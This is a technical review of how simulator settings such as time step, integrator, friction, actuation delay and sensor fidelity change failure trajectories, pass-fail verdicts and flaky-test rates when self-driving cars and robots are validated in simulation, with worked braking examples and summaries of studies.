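# Sensitivity of simulated failure trajectories to simulator settings in safety validation

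## Simulators, settings and failure trajectories

Safety validation means investigating whether an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or an aircraft collision avoidance system, meets its safety requirements in the conditions where it will operate. Engineers do much of this work in simulators because real-world testing is slow and sometimes dangerous. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a car would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that it matches human fatality rates. A change in the software can require new evidence.

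A simulator's settings include how much simulated time passes between updates, how well the tyres grip and how noisy the sensors are. A team usually chooses these settings once and then runs many tests. Any failure it finds occurs at those settings, and a small change to one of them can remove the failure, create a different one or redirect the search for failures.

### A simulated test, step by step

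In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested the emergency braking of Autoware Mini, a driving program that also runs on a research car at the University of Tartu. Autoware Mini is the system under test, meaning the controller whose safety is being evaluated.

In the scenario, a car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. Three numbers define each test: the car's target speed, the distance that triggers the pedestrian's crossing and the pedestrian's walking speed. The simulator, CARLA, computes what the car's lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) would return from the current scene. Autoware Mini uses these data to detect obstacles, plan a path and issue steering, throttle and brake commands. CARLA applies the commands to its physical model of the car, moves the pedestrian and advances the clock by one step, which is 0.15 seconds in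 this study. This loop repeats from each new state until the scenario ends. The record of all the states is called the trace.

The test software uses the trace to compute a verdict and a continuous number, such as the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. Sorokin and colleagues count the run as a failure if the distance between them falls below 1 while the car is moving. One safety margin, ρ, that fits this rule is the smallest distance while the car is moving, minus 1. It is positive when the run passes and negative when it fails, and its size measures how far the run was from the boundary between passing and failing.

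Requirements with several parts need a little more work. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. At any instant one sufficient separation is enough for safety, so the margin at that instant is the larger of the two surpluses. The margin of the run is the smallest such value over time:

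ρ = min over t of max(d_h(t) − 500, d_v(t) − 100)

If the separations at the worst instant are 400 and 150 feet, ρ is max(−100, 50) = 50 and the run passes. If they are 480 and 70 feet, ρ is max(−20, −30) = −20 and the run fails. Corso and colleagues call ρ "robustness", which other researchers use to mean stability under changes. Sign conventions also differ. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) uses an evaluation function f that rises as a run approaches failure. A run fails when f exceeds a threshold γ, so γ − f corresponds to ρ.

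A failure trajectory is a sequence of states and disturbances that ends with ρ below zero.

### The four inputs of a run

A run is a function of four inputs:

τ = sim(x, w, k, θ)

Here τ is the trace and x holds the scenario parameters, such as the pedestrian's walking speed. The disturbances w are random or adversarial inputs during the run. The Stanford AI Lab lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather as examples. The random seed k initialises the simulator's random number generator. The settings θ determine how the simulator models and computes the world, and θ0 denotes the nominal settings used in the validation campaign.

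Sensor noise illustrates the difference between disturbances, w, and settings, θ. The error in one lidar reading is a disturbance, while the standard deviation of the distribution from which the simulator draws such errors is a setting.

The formula assumes that the same four inputs always give the same trace. Variations in computing time can break that assumption in a simulator whose parts run asynchronously. A test is called flaky if its verdict differs between identical runs.

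Of the four inputs, θ is the one researchers usually leave fixed, partly because of the standard mathematics. Corso and colleagues write a run as s = f(x), where their x means the disturbances, and assume that the system and the environment are fixed, "making disturbances the only way to affect the system". Every setting is then part of f. *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) writes the settings as a separate argument, but it also fixes its reference settings in advance, at the values that the simulator's makers recommend.

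Simulator settings are also partly a matter of habit. Sorokin and colleagues observe that fidelity remains a fixed design choice in current testing pipelines. In their own Autoware experiments, they chose the CARLA step size after preliminary trials and otherwise kept the default configuration. This is a normal way to report an experiment, but a reader who wants to know the tyre friction has to look up CARLA's defaults.

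Simulators also have many settings. Schlichting and colleagues varied 16 in a commercial driving simulator, and the 13 that take discrete values allow 128,000 combinations on their own.

### Four classes of settings

Numerical settings control how the computer solves the equations of motion. They include the time step and the integrator, which computes the next state from the current one. A smaller time step approximates continuous motion more closely but takes more computing. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 2.1 metres in one 0.15-second step, which is a large distance when a pass-fail rule depends on differences of a metre or less.

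Physical settings describe bodies and machinery. They include mass, friction, the lag between a brake command and the braking force, and the choice of vehicle model. A kinematic bicycle model merges the wheels of each axle into one and derives the car's motion from speed and steering angle. It leaves out tyre forces, so the simulated car cannot skid. CARLA computes rigid-body physics instead. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2024) swapped one vehicle model for another and kept the motion controller and its configuration the same, so their comparison isolates the change in θ well.

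Sensing settings determine what the system under test perceives. Fifteen of the 16 settings in *SAVME* are sensing settings, nine for the camera and six for the lidar. They switch shadows, lens effects and sensor noise on or off, set how many times a simulated laser ray may bounce, and limit the camera's viewing distance to between 10 and 5,000 metres. A car whose camera shows nothing beyond 10 metres will brake late, however good its software is. The remaining setting, the simulation rate, ranges from 2 to 10 updates per second. It is a numerical setting, but where the sensors run on the same clock, it also determines how often the controller receives new data.

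Behavioural settings are the models of other road users. A simulated driver may follow a fixed path at a fixed speed or react to the car under test. A driver who reacts can brake and prevent a collision that would happen if the driver kept to a fixed path and speed.

Some quantities, such as the friction between tyre and road, can be either a scenario parameter or a simulator setting, depending on the purpose of the test. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test set-up into six components and assign road characteristics and environmental conditions to "scenario" but vehicle dynamics to "actuation", and friction belongs to both. If a team varies friction to find out how its car copes with wet roads, friction is a scenario parameter, and a failure at a low value is a finding about wet roads. If the team means to test an ordinary dry road and enters a friction coefficient of 0.9 because nobody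 has measured the real one, the number is a setting that stands for an unknown, and a failure that vanishes at 0.8 is suspect.

By the textbook formula for braking distance, v²/(2μg), a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 10.9 metres to stop when the friction coefficient μ is 0.9, and about 12.3 metres when it is 0.8. A team that is unsure of μ by 0.1 is therefore unsure of the stopping point by about 1.4 metres.

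A random seed can also serve as a scenario parameter. In a highway test, Sorokin and colleagues include the seed that governs the other vehicles' behaviour among the variables to search over. Researchers running a sensitivity study therefore have to state each quantity's role before they change anything.

### Low and high fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces sensing, motion and interaction in the real world. High-fidelity simulators such as CARLA compute detailed physics and realistic sensor data. Low-fidelity simulators such as CommonRoad, a lightweight two-dimensional program, simplify sensing, motion or both. They often supply the true positions of obstacles instead of simulating a sensor. Lower fidelity can make tests faster, but it may also change the verdict. Sorokin and colleagues found that a low-fidelity test ran 1.8 times as fast as its high-fidelity counterpart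 for emergency braking and 4 times as fast for the highway test.

"High-fidelity" and "low-fidelity" are relative terms. Sorokin and colleagues apply them to different simulators, while Schlichting and colleagues apply them to different settings of a single simulator. Both studies use the high-fidelity runs as the reference, though these also come from a model. A simulator can err relative to the reference by showing a failure that the reference does not (a spurious failure) or by not showing one that the reference does (a missed failure).

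Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study across several companies, said that a simulator's fidelity depends on the purpose of the test. A simulator adequate for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. The possible values of θ therefore should not all be ranked on a single scale from crude to realistic, since one choice may model motion well and cameras badly while another does the reverse.

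### Three validation tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. One is falsification, the search for any disturbance sequence w that makes the system fail (ρ < 0). It yields a counterexample but no information about how often such failures would occur.

Most-likely-failure analysis adds a probability model p(w), which engineers build from expert knowledge or data, and looks for the failure with the highest p(w). The model matters because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment and cause a collision that no controller could avoid.

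Failure probability estimation asks for a number, the probability that a run fails when the disturbances follow the model:

P_fail = E[1{ρ < 0}]

The expression in the brackets is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the share of runs that fail. Researchers can't compute this value exactly for complex systems, so they estimate it from samples. Because failures are rare, they often use importance sampling, which draws dangerous disturbances more often than p(w) would and reweights the results to correct for this.

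All three tasks also apply to searches that vary x instead of w. Such searches are common in driving research. For example, the emergency-braking search by Sorokin and colleagues varies only the three scenario parameters.

When a search returns many failures, it also matters which ones it finds. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that a system may fail in several distinct ways, and that methods that converge on a single optimum do not capture them all. The set of failures found therefore depends on the search method as well as on the system.

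### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and searched for near mid-air collisions. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually favours those that earn more. The actions here are the disturbances. At each time step the learning program observes the simulator's state s, chooses a disturbance w, and the simulator advances by one step. The reward has three cases:

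- R_E, a constant that is zero or positive, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d, if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure;
- log p(w | s), the log-likelihood of the chosen disturbance, at every step before the end.

Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the rewards. Adding the log-probabilities of the disturbances gives the logarithm of their joint probability, so among runs that end in failure, the one whose disturbances are jointly most probable has the highest total. If the gap between the failure reward R_E and the penalty −d is large enough, finding a failure takes priority over finding a likely one. The miss distance d guides the search before it has found any failure, because a near miss is penalised less than a harmless run.

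Under this reward, a failure caused by several small sensor errors can score higher than one caused by a single large error. Suppose the sensor noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, and two runs of equal length both end in a collision. The first needs a single error of three standard deviations, which lowers the log-likelihood by 3²/2 = 4.5. The second needs five errors of one standard deviation each, which lower it by 5 × 1²/2 = 2.5. The second run gets the higher reward, and its probability density is about seven times as high. The severity of the collision does not affect the reward, because every failure receives the same R_E.

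The ACAS X software came as a binary file with hidden internal state, so Lee and colleagues could not use the simulator's full state to guide the search. Instead, the search chose a random seed at each step, and the seed determined the disturbance. They looked for the best sequence of seeds with a tree search, which tries many sequences and returns more often to the promising ones. The same sequence can be used to replay the failure. The article also describes differential stress testing, which searches for failures that occur in one system but not in a baseline system.

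### The question in exact form

The reward depends on the states that the simulator computes and on the miss distance at the end, so θ affects it at every step. The same is true of any search that the safety margin guides. How, then, do the verdict, the trajectory, the set of failures found and the failure probability change when only θ changes, from θ0 to some other value θ1? Each part of the question is a comparison with its own conditions:

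- **Verdict:** whether ρ has the same sign at θ0 and θ1, with x, w and k unchanged.
- **Trajectory:** how far sim(x, w, k, θ1) departs from sim(x, w, k, θ0), which can be a long way even when both runs fail.
- **Set of failures found:** which failures the same search method finds at θ1 with the same budget. Here w or x is free to differ, because the search chooses it anew.
- **Failure probability:** the difference between P_fail(θ1) and P_fail(θ0). A setting can alter this probability by changing which disturbances lead to failure or, if it is something like a noise level, by changing how often those disturbances occur.

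## How a changed setting alters a known failure

When only one setting changes, the new run starts from the same state as the old one and then diverges from it. The system under test reacts to the altered states, and its reactions can shrink or enlarge the difference. Whether the new run counts as a failure depends only on the sign of its safety margin. A single formula for a braking car illustrates much of this.

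### A braking car

A car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards an obstacle 27 m ahead. Its brakes take effect after a delay of 0.5 s and then slow it as hard as friction allows, at μg, where μ is 0.6 and g is 9.81 m/s². The car covers 7.5 m before it starts to slow and about 19.11 m while braking. The safety margin is what remains of the 27 m:

ρ = 27 − 7.5 − 225/(2 · 9.81 · 0.6) ≈ 0.39 m

The run passes narrowly. The margin falls to zero if the friction coefficient drops to about 0.588, which lengthens the braking distance to 19.5 m. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 1.5 cm to the stopping distance at this speed, so 26 ms more delay also makes the run fail.

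Changes that are too small to cause a collision alone can cause one together. A friction coefficient of 0.593 leaves a margin of 0.16 m, and so does an extra delay of 15 ms. With both changes, the car hits the obstacle. A team that varied one setting at a time over these ranges would conclude that both changes were harmless.

A small change in a setting can just as easily remove a failure. A campaign run at a friction of 0.58 would find a collision, with a margin of −0.27 m and an impact speed of about 1.8 m/s. At 0.59, the margin is +0.06 m and there is no collision. The margin changes smoothly between the two values, but the verdict changes abruptly because it depends only on the margin's sign.

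The friction coefficient in a configuration file may also differ from the simulated car's actual grip. In tests of *OSC2Runner* (2026), a tool for running scripted scenarios in CARLA, a coefficient of 0.4 capped deceleration at 3.5 m/s², although μg would allow 3.9. With the same shortfall of about 11 per cent, the car in the braking example would need 21.4 m to brake and would collide. In another of these tests, on a dry road with a smooth-braking command, the controller limited deceleration to 2.5 m/s². By the formula, tyres can supply that at any coefficient above about 0.25, so moderate changes in friction would not affect the stop.

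*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) maps the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions with 430 simulations, at 43 speeds and ten friction levels. Every manoeuvre began with the collision one second away. The range of speeds at which the car could avoid it shrank as friction fell, and below a friction level of 0.3 no speed was safe. A grid like this locates the boundary only to within the spacing between its points. In the braking example, friction levels 0.1 apart would show that the verdict changes somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6.

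### The time step and the integrator

The stopping formula treats motion as continuous, but a simulator advances in steps of length h. Explicit Euler, the simplest integrator, moves the car through each step at the speed it had at the start of the step. A braking car is fastest at the start of each step, so the method overestimates the distance. The error in one step is h/2 times the speed lost in that step. Over a complete stop, the speed losses add up to the initial speed v, so the total error is about vh/2.

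Semi-implicit Euler updates the speed first and then moves the car at the new, lower speed. It therefore underestimates the braking distance by about the same amount. The results for the example, where the exact braking distance is 19.11 m and the exact margin 0.39 m, are as follows:

| Time step | Explicit Euler: braking distance | Margin | Semi-implicit Euler: braking distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
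| 0.05 s | 19.49 m | +0.01 m | 18.74 m | +0.76 m |
| 0.1 s | 19.87 m | −0.37 m | 18.37 m | +1.13 m |

With explicit Euler, the car just passes at a step of 0.05 s and fails at 0.1 s. The failure in the table is spurious, since the car passes in the exact solution. With semi-implicit Euler, the car passes at both steps, and the coarser step makes it look safer. This error is more dangerous because it can hide a real failure. For example, at a friction of 0.58, semi-implicit Euler with a step of 0.1 s gives a margin of +0.47 m, while the exact margin is −0.27 m.

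The time step can also change the delay. If commands take effect only at the start of a step, a delay of 0.5 s lasts exactly ten steps of 0.05 s, but with steps of 0.15 s it grows to four steps, or 0.6 s. The car then travels another 1.5 m before braking, almost four times its margin. Coarse steps are tempting because they save computing time. Sorokin and colleagues mention testing methods that adjust the frame rate for this reason, which reduces accuracy.

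The usual check is to shorten the time step until the result stops changing. *Generalized Task-Driven Design of Soft Robots via Reduced-Order FEM-based Surrogate Modeling* (2026) describes simulations of a soft gripper lifting an object, with the actuation pressure, friction and object fixed. The object's maximum height rose as the time step was shortened, and settled only at 1/2400 s and below. A test that required a certain height could therefore fail at a coarse step and pass at a fine one.

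This check needs more than one output, because agreement on a single output can favour the wrong setting. *CarCrashNet* (2026) compares time-step settings in one simulated crash, a Toyota Yaris hitting a rigid wall head-on. The largest fixed step came closer to the reference program on the peak force against the wall, but did worse on the car's internal energy and on the overall score, which was best for a step half as long.

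### How a deviation grows or shrinks

The braking example has a formula for its margin, which a full driving simulation does not. The same reasoning carries over if one follows the state from step to step. Write one step of the closed loop as

s(t+1) = F(s(t), w(t), θ)

F contains the system under test as well as the simulator, because the controller's reaction helps to determine the next state. Now run the scenario twice with the same disturbances w, once at θ0 and once at θ0 + Δθ, and let δ(t) be the difference between the two states at step t. If Δθ is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

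δ(t+1) ≈ A(t) δ(t) + B(t) Δθ, with δ(0) = 0

Here A(t) is the derivative of F with respect to the state and B(t) is its derivative with respect to the setting, both evaluated along the original run. If the state has several components, A(t) is a matrix. At each step, the changed setting adds a new deviation, B(t)Δθ, and A(t) determines how the accumulated deviation carries over to the next step.

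If the state is a single number and A and B are constants a and b, the deviation after T steps is bΔθ(1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1)). After 50 steps, this is about 10 times bΔθ for a = 0.9, 50 times for a = 1 and 1,164 times for a = 1.1. The change in the setting adds the same amount, bΔθ, at each step in all three cases.

A well-designed feedback controller keeps deviations small. If a car with spare braking force is going too fast, it brakes harder and removes part of the error, which corresponds to a value of a below 1. A car already braking at full force cannot do this. If friction is lower by 0.01, it loses 0.098 m/s less speed every second than in the original run. The position error grows with the square of the braking time and reaches 0.32 m after the 2.55 s of the example. Dividing the margin of 0.39 m by this rate of 0.32 m per 0.01 of friction gives a predicted verdict flip at a friction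 of 0.588, the same as the exact calculation. Late braking makes a run sensitive because it leaves the controller no spare braking force to correct errors.

*Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* provides evidence for this from a race car. Sagmeister's team gave the controller in simulation the target trajectory recorded during an autonomous lap at Monza in 2023. They changed one element of the vehicle model at a time and ran 30 laps with each version, because runs with the same settings also differed slightly. Their main measure was the car's greatest sideways distance from the target trajectory.

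The baseline model differed from the real car's value by about 0.1 m on average, as did a version with 10 per cent less downforce and a version whose actuators responded without delay. Leaving out the shift of load between the tyres doubled the error to about 0.2 m. Changing the tyre model, or merging the wheels of each axle, raised the error to between 0.3 and 0.4 m, more than 40 per cent of the real value.

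Another experiment scaled the speed along the same path, so that sideways acceleration changed with the square of the speed, and compared each version of the model with the baseline. For most versions, the disagreement grew steeply as the car approached the limit of its grip. A 10 per cent reduction in grip made the least difference in gentle driving, but near the limit its effect was more than 18 times that of any simplification of the model. This measure squares the distances, so in metres the factor is a little over four. The effect of leaving out the actuator delay, however, did not fade at low acceleration.

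The controller in this study is designed to tolerate errors in its model of the car, and the researchers expect larger differences with simpler controllers. They also measured tracking errors rather than whether each run passed or failed. A tracking error of 0.3 m is harmless on an empty track but would matter beside a wall.

A setting can also change A(t), which changes the effect of every small disturbance. *Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* (2025) ran the same traffic conflict ten times at each of three friction values and measured the smallest time to collision, which is the time the vehicles would have needed to collide if they had kept their course and speed. Its standard deviation rose from 0.009 s to 0.047 s when friction fell from 0.7 to 0.35. This is about a fivefold increase, but the ratio is rough because there were only ten runs per value.

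### Contact and changes of plan

The linear recursion assumes that F is smooth, an assumption that fails when objects touch. A gripper that arrives a millimetre to one side may push an object away instead of closing around it, and from then on the two runs have little in common. Contact is also hard to compute. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) reports that steps of 0.01 s often worked well but occasionally caused numerical problems when the simulator had many contacts to resolve at once, so it used steps of 0.005 s. A setting can therefore seem adequate in most runs but fail in those with the most contact.

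Decisions inside the system under test have the same effect. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) tests a car that has to cross a street on which five other vehicles have right of way. The car's controller predicts the gaps between them, discards those it cannot reach without breaking the speed limit and aims for the nearest one left. If a changed setting delays the car by a few hundredths of a second, a gap that was barely reachable may become unreachable. The controller then aims for a later gap and the car arrives at a quite different time, which may cause a collision or prevent one.

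A verdict can therefore change in two ways. First, the margin can pass gradually through zero, as in the braking example, and an engineer who knows the margin and its rate of change can predict roughly where the verdict will change. Second, the margin can jump after a new contact or a change of plan. A run that passes by several metres can then fail after a tiny change in settings, and the derivative at the nominal settings does not predict this.

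### Experiments with delay and sensing

Researchers usually study delay in CARLA by pausing the simulator until the driving program has computed a command, then waiting before applying it. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, the car keeps following the previous command for a chosen time after the program computes a new one. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a variant in which the car skips several decisions and keeps its last steering, throttle and brake commands in the meantime.

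*SWIFT* (2026) reports the largest effects. It delayed the commands of a driving model on Bench2Drive, a set of test routes in CARLA, and left the model itself unchanged. At every delay, the model drove 220 routes with each of three random seeds. The average driving score was 75.6 at a delay of 100 ms, 50.2 at 500 ms and 11.3 at 1,000 ms. The number of successful runs fell from 344 out of 660 (52 per cent) at the shortest delay to 6 (less than 1 per cent) at the longest.

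Increasing the delay also made the model decide less often. It made each decision only after the previous one had taken effect, so at 1,000 ms it decided only once per second. The drop in the score therefore reflects both changes. One comparison in the multi-resolution study separates them by adding 50 ms of delay while keeping the controller's period at 50 ms. For delays of 100 to 200 ms, the study also lengthens the period.

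Nascimento and his co-authors delayed the controller's perception instead of its commands. With a delay of about 0.29 s, the odds of a collision were 0.65 times those without any injected fault, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a delay of about 0.58 s, the odds tripled. The smallest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 m in the baseline runs and fell by 0.95 m with the shorter delay and 1.27 m with the longer one. At face value this looks like the braking example on a larger scale, where the margin shrinks gradually and the verdicts change only once the distance reaches zero in enough runs.

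The distance results need caution, though. Across all types of fault, the average smallest distance in the "permanent" condition was 1.73 m below the baseline. In these runs the software decided once, at the start, whether the fault would occur, with a probability between 1 and 50 per cent, so on average only about 18 per cent of the runs can have contained a fault. Even if the smallest distance in all of those had been zero, the average would have fallen by only about 1.6 m, so something else must have differed between the baseline runs and those with the injection software switched on. The collision results look sounder, since the odds at fault probabilities of 1 and 5 per cent did not differ detectably from the baseline.

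The same experiments show that the direction of a change can matter as much as its size. The researchers rotated the perceived positions of the other vehicles, as a badly calibrated camera would. Rotations to the right of 5, 10, 20 and 25 degrees multiplied the odds of a collision by 1.3, 4.1, 5.3 and 7.2, although the 5-degree effect was not statistically significant. The same rotations to the left had no detectable effect. The researchers suspect that the road layout and traffic direction explain the difference. Testing only leftward rotations would have made the car appear robust to poor calibration.

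### Replaying a recorded failure

All these comparisons depend on holding the rest of the run fixed. What that means in practice depends on what the test software recorded.

The most direct method is to record the disturbances, such as a 0.3 m error in a distance reading at 2.0 s, and feed the same values into the new run. The system under test and the other road users still react to what happens in the new run. Some recorded values may no longer apply, such as an error in the reading of a pedestrian who is now hidden behind a van.

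Another method, which Lee and colleagues used for ACAS X, records only the random seeds and lets the simulator generate the disturbances again.

Software can also record paths and force vehicles or pedestrians to follow them. This keeps their motion identical, but removing their reactions can itself cause a collision. The race-car study replayed the planned trajectory, which gave every vehicle model the same target but ruled out any change of plan. If the recording contains the commands of the system under test, the replay shows whether those commands fail under the new setting, but not whether the controller would have issued them.

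Replaying a seed with a different time step can change the disturbances without any warning. Suppose a simulator draws one sensor error per step and a collision depends on an unusually large error at 2.0 s. With steps of 0.05 s, that error is the 40th random number. With steps of 0.025 s, the 40th number is used at 1.0 s, and the error at 2.0 s is the 80th number, which is unrelated to the 40th. If the collision disappears, the engineer cannot tell whether the finer step or the new sensor errors prevented it.

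Other settings can also shift the sequence of random numbers. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, use epidemic models to explain this problem. A model that includes a vaccine with no effect still draws a random number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine works. Every later event then receives a different number, and the epidemic may take another course. In a driving simulator, an extra vehicle or additional laser rays could have the same result.

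Lee's team set a new seed at every step, so an extra draw in one step cannot change the random numbers in the next. But the seeds are tied to step numbers, so changing the step length applies them at different simulated times. The simulator also draws each disturbance from a distribution that may depend on the current state, so the same seed can produce a different disturbance once the state has changed.

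As a remedy, Buffalo and his co-authors propose computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "front lidar, 2.0 s", instead of taking the next number in a sequence. An event that occurs in both runs then receives the same number, however many other draws came before it. They also suggest a placebo test, which adds draws whose values are never used and checks whether the outcome changes. A change shows that the random numbers are misaligned, but the absence of one does not rule out misalignment in other cases.

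*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) compares two ways of assigning random numbers in a model of severe bleeding after childbirth. Researchers ran pairs of simulations with the same seed, one with a preventive treatment and one without. The results within each pair were more closely correlated when random numbers were tied to specific events than when a central generator supplied them in order.

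Event labels help less when a disturbance acts continuously, as wind does. If a simulator draws a new random acceleration with standard deviation σ at every step of length h, the change in speed after T seconds has variance σ²hT. Halving h therefore halves the variance, even with σ unchanged. Scaling σ by 1/√h corrects the variance, but the gusts still come at different times.

A better solution is to define the disturbance in physical time. *Single-seed generation of Brownian paths and integrals* (2024) describes how one seed can fix an entire random path. To find the path's value at a given time, the program repeatedly halves the interval around that time. For standard Brownian motion, the value halfway between times s and u is a random draw with mean (w(s) + w(u))/2 and variance (u − s)/4. The seed for each draw depends on its place in the sequence of halvings, so a coarse and a fine simulation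 sample the same path at different times. *Adaptive Brownian Dynamics* (2021) explains that programs that reject a step and repeat it in smaller ones must build the new random increments from the old one, because fresh draws would bias the path.

Even replaying a failure with identical inputs does not always establish its cause. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines robot simulations in which objects sometimes shot away on contact. In 37 runs of a task in which a robot places a can in a basket, the can was typically moving at 0.15 m/s just before such an event. Its speed then rose by a median of 5.7 m/s, and in one case by 21.6 m/s, within a single 4 ms step. The robot failed in 21 of the 37 runs.

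The researchers changed how the physics engine carries contact information from one step to the next, then replayed the recorded actions from the beginning. The sudden jump occurred in only 2 of the 37 runs, and 27 runs passed instead of 16, so at least 11 failures became passes. In a separate bowl-stacking task, 6 of 8 runs passed, where none had before.

Changing the contact setting from the first step removed some of the failures, but so did changing each of the other simulation parameters that the researchers varied from that step. Any such change shifts the can slightly before the robot touches it, so the exact arrangement that triggered the jump may never arise. Capping the can's speed at 2 m/s prevented none of the failures. The replays show that small changes could prevent the failures, but not which setting caused them. Changing a setting only a few steps before contact would test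 its effect more directly, because the original and changed runs would be identical up to that point.

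## Variation between runs with unchanged settings

Replaying a run with a changed setting shows that setting's effect only if the run would otherwise have come out the same. Many simulators do not guarantee this, so a test can pass in one run and fail in the next with the same scenario, disturbances, seed and settings. An engineer who sees a failure disappear at a finer time step therefore needs to know how often it disappears in repeated runs with nothing changed.

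### Seeded randomness and nondeterminism

Some variation is deliberate. A simulated lidar may drop weak reflections at random, and simulated drivers may pick their actions from a probability distribution. The random seed k controls this variation, so reusing the seed should reproduce the run. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2026) contrasts this deliberate variation with unintentional nondeterminism, which no seed controls.

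Parallel execution is one source of unintentional nondeterminism. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine 4, and game engines do many calculations at once, without a guaranteed order, to draw images quickly. The order matters because computers round their results. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The closed loop can enlarge such differences just as it enlarges the effect of a changed setting. If a deviation grows by 10 per cent per step, one micrometre becomes a centimetre after 97 steps, or just under five seconds at 20 updates per second.

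Timing also causes variation between runs. If the simulator schedules its work by the real clock, a busy computer can deliver a camera image to the driving program one step later than in an earlier run. The program then reacts to a slightly different scene.

A fixed seed does not always control even a simulator's deliberate randomness. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) reports that CARLA's pedestrians move randomly even with the same seed. If one walks onto the spot where another should appear, CARLA creates fewer pedestrians than the test specifies, so the scenario itself differs between runs.

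### Flaky tests in driving simulators

Early evidence of variation between runs concerned trajectories rather than pass/fail verdicts. Chance and colleagues (2022) repeated six scenarios at a T-junction in CARLA. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) report in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* that the paths of vehicles and pedestrians differed by centimetres between those runs. Differences this small can change the verdict when the margin is narrow, but not when a run passes by metres.

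Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how often a test's verdict changes between runs in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving system and ran each test ten times. In four of the combinations, the car drove through a small town with other traffic, and each test had four requirements: stay in lane, keep clear of other vehicles, keep clear of static objects and reach the destination in time. In the fifth, the car drove alone on a single-lane road and only had to keep its lane. The table gives the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others, from the least to the most affected requirement.

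| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Share with changing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several neural networks plus a classical controller) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| CARLA, TransFuser (one neural network) | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, lane keeping only | 1,000 | 1% |

Amini and his co-authors conclude that BeamNG is more prone to flaky results than CARLA, but they pair each simulator with its own autopilot, so the difference could come from the autopilots. The difference between the two BeamNG rows more clearly comes from the scenarios, because both rows use the same simulator and autopilot. The lane-keeping verdict changed in about 66 per cent of tests in the town and 1 per cent on the empty road. A rate of flaky tests therefore applies to a particular combination of simulator,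 driving system and scenarios, and a team cannot reuse the rate from someone else's study.

Discarding strange-looking runs as simulator errors would miss many flaky tests, because their runs look like ordinary driving. The researchers watched ten reruns of each of 40 flaky tests and saw a physical impossibility in only one test, where the street disappeared under the car. In eight others the car began to spin. Most of the rest looked like ordinary driving. In nine tests the car hit another vehicle in some runs but not in others, and in another eight it stopped for no apparent reason or failed to move off after a traffic light turned green.

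Osikowicz and his co-authors provide the most detailed measurements for CARLA. In 2026, they tested TransFuser++, a driving system that converts camera and lidar data directly into steering, throttle and brake commands, in CARLA 0.9.15. They ran each of the 220 Bench2Drive routes ten times. Each route is about 150 metres long and has one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. On 96 routes (43.6 per cent), the number of violations of at least one safety requirement differed between runs, and 46 of these routes produced three or more different results.

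Under this definition, a test can be flaky even if its verdict never changes. A run with one collision and a run with two count as different results although both fail, so the share of scenarios that passed in some runs and failed in others may be lower than 43.6 per cent.

Across the 96 flaky scenarios, the standard deviation of the number of collisions with other vehicles averaged 0.32, about the value that a single collision in ten runs would give. Only violations for driving too slowly for the surrounding traffic varied more, at 0.47, and all other requirements averaged below 0.1. In one motorway scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes accelerated past the test car before cutting in, which caused a severe collision that ended the drive. In other runs it cut in while still behind, and the test car recovered from a milder collision.

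Some of the variation may come from the collision counter. The 2025 workshop study by Osikowicz and colleagues describes a scenario in which the car drove through a street barrier the same way every time, yet CARLA reported from zero to five collisions. A verdict can therefore change even when the trajectory barely changes. CARLA 0.9.15 also has a known fault in its collision detection.

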